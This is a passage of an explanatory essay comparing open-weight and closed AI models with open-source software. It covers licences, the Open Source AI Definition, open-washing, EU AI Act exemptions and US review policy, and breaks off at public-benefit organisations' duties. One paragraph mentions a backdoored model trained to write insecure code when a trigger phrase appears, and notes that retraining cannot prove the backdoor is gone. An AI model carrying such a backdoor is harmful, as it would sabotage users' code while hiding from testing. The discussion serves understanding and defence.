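# Open and closed AI models, and what a commitment to openness is worth from a public-benefit organisation

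## How does an AI model differ from open-source software?

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a small amount of code that uses them to turn an input (a question, a photograph, a page of program code) into an output. The weights are set by a training process rather than written by a programmer. Training adjusts them over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of chips, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the simplest way to divide AI developers is by whether they publish them. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds, and closed if the developer keeps the weights to itself.

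Developers of both open and closed models say they work for the public benefit. Some are non-profits or public institutions. Others are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. When such organisations promise openness, much of the appeal comes from open-source software, which has long given users real control over their tools. How much of that record applies to AI depends on what a model consists of and what a person can do with each part.

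### A file and a connection

People can access an AI model as a file or through a connection, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 both ways within a fortnight. On 16 July 2026 it opened an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model on Moonshot's servers. On 27 July it put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, as Raymond (2026) reported in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* for the Japanese outlet ASCII.

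An API customer writes a few lines of code to send text to the model and get text back. She needs no special hardware and pays by use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) lists K3's API prices as $3 and $15, which by industry convention are the prices per million tokens (word fragments) of input and output. Every request passes through Moonshot's computers, and Moonshot decides which version of the model to run, what to log and whether to keep the account open.

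Someone who downloads K3 receives about 1.5 terabytes of files and no longer needs Moonshot to run the model. She can use it offline, and in five years the same files will still produce the same kind of answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read the full probability distribution, which gives the model's probability for each possible next token. She can therefore see more than an API user, who typically receives only the finished text or at most a few of these probabilities.

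### What goes into a model

A model's weights are the end product of a long process, and a developer can publish or withhold each stage of it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists seventeen components, but seven broader parts are enough to follow the argument.

| Part | With it, a person can | Without it, she |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the text, images and other material from which the training process derives the weights | search for errors, private records or leaked test questions; remove material and train again | can only guess from the outputs what the model learned from |
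| Data-processing code: programs that collect, clean and filter the raw material | see what the developer discarded and build a comparable dataset | has at best a finished dataset, without the choices behind it |
| Training code and settings | repeat the training or vary it | must reconstruct the recipe, even with the data in hand |
| Architecture: the layout of the computation | build an untrained model of the same design | cannot tell what the numbers in the weights file are for |
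| Weights | run, copy and alter the model | depends on somebody who has them |
| Inference code: the program that runs the finished model | run the model as its developer did and check the published test results | must write her own, which takes a specialist |
| Documentation: technical report, description of the data, known limits | learn what the developer tested and what the model is for | finds the limits by trial |

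Most developers who call a model open publish only a few of these parts, usually the architecture and the final weights, according to White and colleagues. These are enough to use and alter a model, but not to find out how it came to be the way it is. In their own research on language models, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) found in *Project Greenhouse* that without the training data, they could not be sure whether a model had worked out an answer or memorised it from a web page.

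### From closed to fully open

Access therefore comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and a large international group of experts, sets out seven levels and classes the first four as closed. The examples for the first six levels come from the report and date from early 2026.

- Fully closed: outsiders cannot use the model at all. Google's Flamingo is the example.
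- Hosted access: outsiders use the model through one particular app or website, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- API access: outsiders connect their own software to the model, as with Anthropic's Claude 4.
- Fine-tuning through an API: customers send in examples, and the developer's servers train a variant for them. OpenAI offered this for GPT-5. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost.
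- Open weights: anyone can download the model, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.
- Weights, data and code with limits on use: BLOOM, from the BigScience research project.
- Fully open: weights, data and code without such limits. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes models of this kind.

The step from an API to open weights is the point at which a developer can no longer reverse its decision. Until then, it can withdraw access, even to models that customers have fine-tuned through the API, because those customers never hold the weights.

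The ladder also combines two things that White and colleagues separate. They use "completeness" for how many parts a developer releases and "openness" for what the licence lets people do with them. BLOOM ranks above R1 because it comes with data and code, but its licence restricts use, while R1's permits broad reuse.

### What open-source software gives its users

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python that other programmers can read. For many languages, a program called a compiler then turns the source code into machine instructions. Most customers of commercial software companies receive only these instructions, so they can run the program but have little chance of understanding or changing it.

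The free software movement began in the 1980s as a protest against that arrangement. Its definition, in the Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?*, rests on four freedoms, numbered from zero for historical reasons:

- freedom 0, to run the program as one wishes, for any purpose
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it
- freedom 2, to pass on copies
- freedom 3, to pass on modified copies

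Freedoms 1 and 3 require the source code, which the Foundation defines as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in". Deliberately scrambled code does not count as source code. "Open source" is a later term with a different philosophy, but the Foundation says nearly all open-source programs are also free software.

A licence turns the freedoms into legal rights. Copyright law reserves copying and alteration to the author, who can grant these rights to everyone by attaching a standard licence such as the MIT, Apache or GNU General Public License. The Foundation insists that the licence allow commercial use and that the author be unable to revoke it unless the user has done something wrong. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of the world's code bases contain open-source software.

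Part of that success comes from facts about software that are not in any licence. People can read source code, rebuild the program cheaply, combine their changes, and run the result on a machine they already own. Each of these facts should be checked for AI models, because a licence can grant all four freedoms even when none of these facts holds.

### Where the comparison fails

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, consists of instructions that people wrote and other people can follow. In *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts the kernel with a language model, whose behaviour emerges in training and is often unpredictable and inexplicable. If a program rejects applicants under forty, some line in the source code compares an age with the number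 40. In a model, the same bias is spread across weights that look like all the others. Researchers have traced some behaviours to particular groups of numbers in a model, but nobody can yet read a whole model as they would a program, and Bengio and colleagues report that such techniques have been used little in production systems.

This matters most for deliberately hidden faults. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ, a compression tool common on Linux systems. White and colleagues cite its discovery and public reporting by the open-source community as an example of how openness protects users. A model can also carry a backdoor, such as a trained tendency to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. Lin and colleagues point out that running the model on an isolated machine does not remove the backdoor. Retraining the model until it passes every test we can think of does not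 prove that the backdoor is gone, either.

Weights resemble the machine instructions that a compiler produces in that they are at least as hard to read, but they are far easier to adapt to a purpose. Few programmers would choose to alter machine instructions directly, whereas developers routinely fine-tune finished weights, even when they hold all the other parts of the model. So the "preferred form for making changes" has no single counterpart in a model. The Open Source Initiative defines it as a combination of the code that made the dataset, the training code, the weights, and the data that the developer may legally share. Others argue that the training data is the true source, since the weights are a statistical digest of it, and people still disagree over the formal definitions of open-source AI on this point. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) makes a point about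 freedom 1 that seems decisive: studying a model in any meaningful sense means studying its data and training procedure, which weights alone do not allow.

White and colleagues argue that software licences fit model weights badly because weights are data, and they call the result an untested legal grey area. Developers still license weights as software. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), for example, defines "software" as the weights, configuration files, code and documentation together, but does not include training data.

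Anyone with the kernel's source can build a working copy on an ordinary computer within hours. Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more modest model, with 688 billion weights, built under a South Korean government programme. Its makers planned the main training run for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or some 860,000 chip-hours. Kimi K3 has four times as many weights.

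Money alone is not enough to reproduce a model from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that this also requires the model's training code and data, and most open-weight developers withhold at least the data. Even with both, the copy would differ from the original. Lin and colleagues explain that the same data, code and random seed produce different weights on different hardware, so they settle for a looser standard, under which a rerun succeeds if the new model scores about as well on the same tests. They admit that this standard relies heavily on words like "reasonable".

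Size explains much of this gap. The same team, at the University of Waterloo, used public data and a handful of graphics processors to train a small model from scratch. Its only job is to improve the order of search results, and a university group can rebuild it. The comparison with software therefore works fairly well for small models, but less well as models grow.

When two programmers improve different parts of an open-source program, a third can read both changes and merge them, so everyone who downloads the new version gets both improvements. Changes to an AI model are harder to combine because fine-tuning typically adjusts a great many weights at once. If one group tunes a model for Welsh and another tunes it for contract law, the result is two separate models, and neither group's work improves the other's. Methods for averaging such models exist and sometimes work well, but nobody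 can review an averaged model line by line.

There is little direct evidence on how the copies spread. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports growth in organisations that specialise in repackaging other people's models, by fine-tuning them or by storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Raymond saw reduced versions of K3 appear on Hugging Face soon after the release. Cooperation of the old kind continues on a large scale, but mostly around the models. Smith and colleagues find it in datasets, benchmarks and software frameworks, which people can read and merge.

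Most open-source programs run on a laptop. Raymond estimates that running K3 at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips and costs 100 to 200 million yen, or roughly a million US dollars. One user's account, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, supports the estimated number of chips. It describes two servers with eight H200s each, about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip, and a first attempt that failed because of a memory bug in the serving software. *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint, concludes that most consumers will never experience what the largest models can do from the download alone.

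Strictly, none of this violates freedom 0. The Free Software Foundation defines the freedom to run a program as not being forbidden or stopped from running it, and says that this has nothing to do with whether the program works in a given environment. A person without a server cluster is therefore free to run K3, even though she lacks the means to do so. Smaller models are more practical to run. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 27-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba at 52 gibibytes, or 29 in a compressed version. Either version fits on a single H200.

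### What carries over

A good deal survives the comparison, and none of it requires anyone to read weights.

An organisation with the hardware can run an open-weight model on its own premises, so a hospital's patient records or a law firm's files can stay in the building. It can also fine-tune the model. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of minority languages that large developers neglect, legal drafting and medical notes.

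An organisation that downloads a model also gains independence from the supplier, because its copy stays the same until the organisation changes it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, a developer of closed models, suspended all customers' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government directive restricted access by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the restriction. Lin and colleagues use the episode to show how an organisation can lose a tool through decisions in which it had no part. As a smaller example, they note that at Fable 5's launch its safeguards (Anthropic's measures against misuse) passed certain requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, and customers have no say over such a policy.

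This independence covers only the current model, because nothing obliges the developer to publish the next one, or to publish it on the same terms. Lin and colleagues warn that an organisation which builds on one developer's releases may reach a dead end when those releases stop. A software project in that position can continue from the source code. Users of an abandoned model can keep fine-tuning it, but they cannot rebuild it with a different architecture or mix of training data.

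Open-weight models share some of the benefits of outside testing that open-source software has. Anyone can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission or monitoring, and can repeat a test on exactly the same weights a year later. Bengio and colleagues expect more examiners to find more flaws, but say this is not guaranteed. These examiners test the model's behaviour, while someone inspecting open-source software can also check how the program produces its behaviour.

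### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that regrets a release can delete the files from its own page, and Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, can take down other copies. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is a real obstacle for casual users with bad intentions but a weak one for determined people, since everyone who saved the files still has them and can post them elsewhere. The files work without any contact with the developer, so the developer cannot disable them. It usually cannot find out who has a copy either.

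A licence does little to prevent misuse. A developer can prohibit certain uses, but to enforce the ban it must find the offender and go to court, possibly in another country. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

Released software, like released model weights, cannot be recalled, and the free software tradition regards that as a virtue. The two differ in how serious faults get fixed. Software projects publish a correction, which many programs install automatically. The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but users have to notice, download the new files and redo any fine-tuning they had done on the old ones. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee that updates will reach users. Some users will prefer the old version because it lacks the correction,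 which raises the question of misuse. The developer of a closed model can replace or withdraw it for everyone at once, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but only while the weights remain secret. A stolen copy would be as permanent as a published one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft up to December 2025.

Critics of the permanence of open releases tend to overlook its value to a promise of openness. A developer cannot take back models it has already published, whatever later happens to its board, owners or finances, although it can abandon a promise to publish its next model at any time.

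### One fault in three settings

Suppose a hospital pharmacist notices that a tool gives the wrong dose for a child whenever somebody enters the child's weight in pounds.

If the tool is an open-source program, the pharmacist can look for the cause herself or ask a colleague who programs. They search the source code for the unit conversion and find a branch that treats pounds as kilograms. The code shows exactly which entries trigger the fault. They correct one line, rebuild the program in minutes and run its tests. Then they send the correction to the project's maintainers, who can check it and include it in the next version for every hospital. If the maintainers refuse, the licence allows the pharmacist to publish a corrected version herself.

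If the tool is an open-weight model on the hospital's own server, she can examine the symptom in detail. She can ask the question in a thousand wordings, on weights that do not change between tests, and record the probability the model assigns to the right and wrong numbers each time. But she cannot find the cause. The weights contain no line of code that converts pounds, and if the developer has not released the training data, she cannot check it for a faulty dosing table. She can fine-tune the model on several hundred correct examples, but she then has to test everything again, because the error may survive in a wording she did not think of and the extra training may have damaged something else. It would probably be wiser to leave the weights alone and use a few lines of ordinary code for the arithmetic. If the licence allows it, she can share the tuned model, the examples and the test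 questions. The developer may use them for its next model or ignore them, but every other copy of the current model will keep making the mistake until its owner corrects it.

With a fully open model, she could also search the training data for the bad table, delete it and train the model again. Lin and colleagues call this remedy straightforward, but caution that nobody can promise the new model will be as good as the old one. A university partner might do this for a small model in its spare time, but no hospital could afford to do it for one as large as K3.

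If the tool is a closed model behind an API, she sees only her questions and its answers. She can run the same thousand tests, at the developer's price and within its terms of use, but the developer may replace the model overnight, and the fault may then disappear or come back without explanation. She can put her own arithmetic code in front of the model and, if the developer offers fine-tuning, order a variant that stays on the developer's servers. She has no access to the model itself, so she can share only a report and a set of test questions. If the developer takes the report seriously, it can correct the model once, and every hospital that uses the service gets the correction at the same time, including those that never heard of the problem. If the developer decides the fault is not worth fixing, nobody else can correct the model.

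## When may an AI model be called open source?

A hospital choosing an AI model would like to know from the label "open source" whether its staff could search the training data for a faulty dosing table. The label is fairly reliable for software, where most programmers respect the Open Source Initiative's 1998 definition. The Initiative approved a separate definition for AI in October 2024, but most prominent open releases do not meet it, and neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US government's review of new models relies on it.

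### The Open Source AI Definition, clause by clause

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition carries the four freedoms of free software over to AI systems. Nobody can exercise them, it adds, without the preferred form for making modifications, which for machine learning consists of:

- Parameters: the weights and any other configuration settings. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from earlier stages of training, appear only as an example of what a developer might include, so the final weights alone seem to be enough.
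- Code: all the source code the developer used to train and run the system, including the programs that filtered the data, the training settings and the tests.
- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The data clause, which is the longest, requires the developer to describe where all the training data came from, what it covers, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. This includes data the developer cannot share. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The clause does not require the developer to release the data itself.

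Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on the records of ten hospitals. It can keep the records confidential and still comply if it publishes the weights, the code and a full account of what the records contained and how doctors labelled them. An eleventh hospital could then arrange its own records in the same way and train a similar model. The Open Source Initiative uses almost exactly this example in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* to explain the purpose of the clause.

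Code must be released under a licence the Initiative has approved, but weights need only be released under approved "terms". The Initiative chose the looser word because it does not know whether copyright covers weights. If copyright does not cover them, there may be nothing to license, and a statement that everyone may use the weights freely could be enough.

Another clause of the definition requires anything called "open source" to come with the code and the data information, whether the developer describes it as a system, a model or a set of weights. Without this clause, a developer could release only weights, call them "open source weights" and claim that the other requirements apply only to complete systems.

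Before the Initiative adopted the text, volunteers checked existing models against it. Five passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because of missing parts, incompatible legal terms or both.

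The Initiative does not treat these results as certificates, and says it will continue to review only legal documents, not individual models. This works tolerably for software, where a glance at the licence and source code settles most cases, but less well when someone has to judge whether a description of several trillion words of text is "sufficiently detailed". Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argued that a standard for AI will ultimately need a compliance process that covers individual systems as well as licences. No such process exists yet, so developers decide for themselves whether their models qualify.

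### Is the training data part of the source?

The fiercest argument over the definition was about training data. In a comment on *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a participant in the Initiative's public consultation compared weights to a compiled program. He said he could rebuild the database program PostgreSQL from its source code if every running copy disappeared, but would need both the training code and the data to rebuild a model whose weights were lost. He concluded that a definition that doesn't require the data does not grant the freedom to modify. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, has also suggested treating software and training data together as the source code, according to OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition*, a rival draft standard.

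The Initiative gives practical and legal reasons for not requiring developers to release all their training data. Its working groups found that people who modify models need the training and data-processing code more than the data. Patients may agree to let their records be used for training but not published. An article on All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, points out that EU copyright law lets developers train on protected works under exceptions for text and data mining, but that these exceptions do not allow them to redistribute the works. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that national laws differ, so a picture of Michelangelo's David may be free to share in one country but not in Italy, where the state claims rights over the statue. Large datasets also contain copyrighted material by accident, and the Initiative does not think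 a model should lose its open-source status when such material is found.

These legal points are sound, but they show only that some developers cannot publish their data. The Initiative also needs to show that a model without its data gives users what open source is supposed to provide. A company may be unable to publish a program's source because it contains code licensed from a supplier, but programmers do not call that program open source. A critic can accept everything the Initiative says about medical records and still conclude that the diagnostic model is a useful open-weight model but not open source.

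The practical reply is stronger, at least on the freedom to modify, because most people who alter a model fine-tune the weights without using the original data. It is weaker on the freedom to study, because researchers need the data for that. Much of the disagreement depends on which of the two freedoms a person cares about more.

The Initiative also worries that a data requirement would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. That niche has since grown. The Initiative's 2025 report praises the Allen Institute for training models entirely on open datasets, and mentions the Common Pile, a large open dataset from EleutherAI. Such models do not yet match the best open-weight ones, so the worry is still partly justified for developers who want to compete at the top.

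In its later explanations the Initiative has moved towards its critics. The FAQ sorts training data into four classes:

- open data, which anyone may copy and pass on
- public data, which anyone may inspect while it stays online
- obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee
- unshareable data, such as personal health records

The FAQ says of open data, "This must be shared." The 2025 report also lists the complete training data as a requirement, but accepts detailed information where the data cannot be distributed. The definition itself only requires developers to describe and list the data. A developer that follows the definition can therefore publish less than one that follows the FAQ or the report. The exception for unshareable data is also loose, because the FAQ requires "explainable reasons" and a company could try to argue that its data is a trade secret.

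### A humbler name, or a set of grades

If developers call too many models open source, one remedy is to give the models that don't qualify a respectable name of their own. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, proposed a standard for open weights. *Toward an Open Weights Definition* (Meeker, 2023) would leave privacy, human rights and rights in the training data out of the standard, and keep only the older principles that anyone may use the work for any purpose.

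The Open Source Alliance, convened by Sam Johnston, presented its Open Weight Definition at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to its press release, *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* (2025), the definition requires that anyone be able to download, use and distribute the model without restrictions, approval or fees. The developer may withhold the training data, and users may have only limited means of studying and modifying the model. The Alliance would reserve "open source" for models that come with their data.

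The Open Weight Definition is stricter than everyday usage, since a model whose licence bans some users would fail it. It requires less disclosure than the Open Source AI Definition, but its licence requirements are no less strict.

White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework instead grades openness in three cumulative classes, based on seventeen components. Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints. Each component needs an open licence that suits its type. The comparison below orders the standards by how much a developer must publish.

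| Standard | Weights | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weight Definition | yes | no | no |
| Model Openness Framework, Class III | yes | no | brief description |
| Model Openness Framework, Class II | yes | yes | brief description |
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | yes | yes | description detailed enough to build an equivalent |
| Model Openness Framework, Class I | yes, with checkpoints | yes | the data itself |

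### What the licences allow

A licence covers only the parts of a model that the developer has released, so a model can have a fully open-source licence even if only its weights are available.

The MIT licence is a few paragraphs long and lets anyone use, alter and sell the work, provided that they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 is longer but similarly permissive. It also grants users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, which users lose if they sue claiming that the work infringes a patent, and it requires people who change files to say so. Neither licence limits who may use the work or for what.

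Meta's Llama licences restrict who may use the models and how. A company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before a model's release must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. This clause affects only a handful of companies, nearly all of them Meta's competitors, and a start-up that passes 700 million users later does not need Meta's permission to keep using that version. Everyone else must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy and display the words "Built with Llama". The Llama 4 terms also withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that others build on the model.

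Some developers use revenue as the threshold. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an earlier model than K3, in July 2025 under an MIT licence with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Stability AI, which makes image generators, lets people use its models for free under its community licence until their annual revenue reaches one million dollars, after which they need a paid licence. The Open Source AI Definition requires that users be free to use a model for any purpose without asking permission, so Meta's and Stability's terms both fail, no matter how few people they affect.

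Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, whose talk features in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), counted licences on Hugging Face. According to *open source ai discovery*, Apache 2.0 and MIT together covered 28% of the models in his sample, while 58% had an "unknown" licence. Strictly speaking, a model without a licence gives its users no clear rights. Open licences are more common among widely used models. The Open Source Initiative reports in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey carry a licence it has approved, but cautions that this does not make them open-source AI.

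### Sixteen releases without a data recipe

For version 1.1 of *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen open releases that it considered notable. None came with the "data recipe", Mozilla's term for the information about training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

The criteria are somewhat muddled. Mozilla lists ten points as "the OSI definition", including free redistribution, source code and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. These come from the older software definition, which does not mention training data. The data recipe is part of the 2024 AI definition, so a model could meet all ten points and still lack it.

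Mozilla's result of "none" is best read as a finding about the best-known releases, which are the ones most people mean by open AI. It does not show that no model meets the standard. OLMo passed the Initiative's trial, and Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model with its weights, data and training code. A sample that included such models should have produced at least one success, so Mozilla either left fully open models out or applied a harsher test than the Initiative's volunteers did.

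### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a model open or open source while withholding what the word implies. To measure it, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, looked for evidence of openness in more than 45 systems that generate text or images, using fourteen dimensions that ranged from training data and code to licences and scientific papers. The most common pattern was open weights with everything else closed. Many developers evaded questions about their training data. Some practised "release by blogpost", in which they announced a model in the style of a scientific publication, with charts and test scores, but never published the documentation scientists would need to check them.

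The two researchers conclude that openness has several elements and comes in degrees, and that judging it by a single feature, such as the licence, invites abuse. The Open Source Initiative disagrees that it comes in degrees. Its director at the time, Stefano Maffulli, described open source as a threshold that a system either passes or does not. A participant in the Initiative's forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* similarly argued that if "open source AI" has several meanings, people who want to deceive have more to choose from.

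The two approaches suit different purposes. A university choosing a model for research should look at all fourteen dimensions, because it may need the data and not care about the licence. A statute that exempts some developers from a duty needs a threshold.

Non-profit backing and public funding do not prevent the practice. In 2025 the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that applies the same approach, called Lumo the least open of the "open" assistants. Lumo's developer, Proton, has a non-profit foundation as its main shareholder. The Index also found that OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded German project, fell short of its own claims for its Teuken models. It traces the practice back to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source. *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser, 2026) begins with a recent target of this criticism,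 Kimi K3.

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, make the same charge against AI companies. They consider a system open if it is transparent, reusable and extensible, and argue that weights alone do not make it transparent enough.

### What the label earns in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, the developer must:

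1. keep technical documentation for the authorities
2. give information to companies that build the model into their products
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Their developers also do not have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unlike other foreign developers.

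To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require the developer to release the training code or the detailed data information that the Open Source AI Definition calls for. A developer can therefore qualify for the European exemption with a model that the Initiative does not consider open source.

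According to the Act's preamble, the third and fourth duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or copyright compliance. Lawmakers evidently did not expect a model called "open" to come with its training data. The public summary is much less detailed than a data recipe, but every developer must provide one, including developers of closed models.

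Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not count as open source if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, sets a limit on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Developers may ask for credit and sell optional services around the model, but they may not charge for access to it. Meta's licence clearly fails because of its threshold of 700 million users. A clause like Kimi K2's is harder to classify because it sets a threshold but requires only a kind of credit.

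The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing such a risk. The developer of such a model must meet all the ordinary duties, however open the model is. It must also test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protecting the weights makes little sense once anyone can download them.

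The main training run of the Korean model A.X K2 was planned to take about 860,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. Assuming the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, depending on the number format. So a model with 688 billion weights can stay below the threshold, but the largest open-weight models may well exceed it.

The Commission began to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, the Initiative's August newsletter (O'Brien, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

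### The American exemption

The United States has no comparable statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme under which developers submit advanced models to the government before release. Officials presented the details to the leading companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the programme covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and that open-weight models are exempt. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, Chinese open-weight models are also exempt.

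All of this comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, so outsiders cannot check how it defines an open-weight model or whether the licence matters. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American reports, adds that officials might later review an exempt model if its capabilities jump.

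The exemption is odd because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so a test can change the outcome only in the weeks beforehand.

Officials were considering much harsher treatment of open models during the same summer. O'Brien, who directs the Open Source Initiative, wrote that Washington was weighing trade block-lists and executive orders against open weights. He argued that a ban would not make the models disappear and would only leave Americans less able to study models that the rest of the world kept using. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the government in an open letter to avoid "premature restrictions", and Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the signatories. Anthropic declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people make biological weapons, and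 he wants mandatory reviews for both open and closed models. Each side's argument suits its business, because open models help sell Nvidia's chips and compete with Anthropic's services. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

The exemption appears to have lasted through the autumn. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had been "strong support" for open-weight models (*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, The Straits Times). But the government has turned against particular Chinese developers. In October it published an order that removes DeepSeek's products, and services built on its models, from the computers of civilian federal agencies, according to the financial blog ZeroHedge (*DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips*, 2026). Officials have also discussed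 making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, Reuters reported (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Hindustan Times). Neither measure stops a private company from downloading Chinese models.

### Why a privilege makes the word worth claiming

Under EU law, a developer whose model is below the threshold for systemic risk has all four duties if it keeps the model closed. It has two if it publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 with the basic information about the model, and still two if it also publishes the training code and data. The law therefore rewards developers for moving from closed to open-weight, but not for moving from open-weight to open source, which lets outsiders study how the model was made. We should expect developers to stop at open weights, and Mozilla's sixteen releases fit that expectation, although trade secrets and fear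 of copyright suits would also discourage developers from going further.

A developer with a restrictive licence, by contrast, gains nothing unless the authorities accept its licence as open. It therefore has a reason to use the words "open source" in public, to claim the exemption and wait for a challenge, and to lobby for a loose definition. Jordan Maris, the Initiative's policy analyst in Europe, warned in 2025 that without a clear definition the term becomes a marketing buzzword. The Commission's guidelines have removed much of the room for developers to stretch the term to cover restrictive licences, but they don't help a customer who reads "open source" and expects the training data to be available.

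In the United States, a company may be able to release a model sooner if it counts as open, because open models are exempt from review. The review is voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, and OpenAI delayed a group of models while officials completed the framework. A company that promises to publish its weights can hope to avoid the wait, but it is unclear whether the exemption applies if the weights come later. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before anyone could download it, and Mozilla's ranking of leading models has a separate category for weights "promised, not shipped". If an American company followed the same timetable, its model would be closed at launch, and the company could claim the exemption only because it had promised to publish the weights.

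## What does a public-benefit organisation owe the public?

A developer that promises to publish a model's weights may later decide not to, and its legal form determines who, if anyone, can object. A US charity must pursue the purpose in its founding documents. A public benefit corporation must weigh its purpose against its shareholders' returns. A public institution answers to the government that created and funds it. Legislators did not have AI models in mind when they wrote these rules, so a duty to be open has to come from an organisation's own stated purpose or from a separate agreement.

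### A charity's purpose and its enforcers

A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to the purpose in its certificate (or articles) of incorporation. OpenAI began as a charity in Delaware in 2015, and its articles give its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The articles also rule out "the private gain of any person", according to an April 2025 open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, non-profits and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's restructuring plans.

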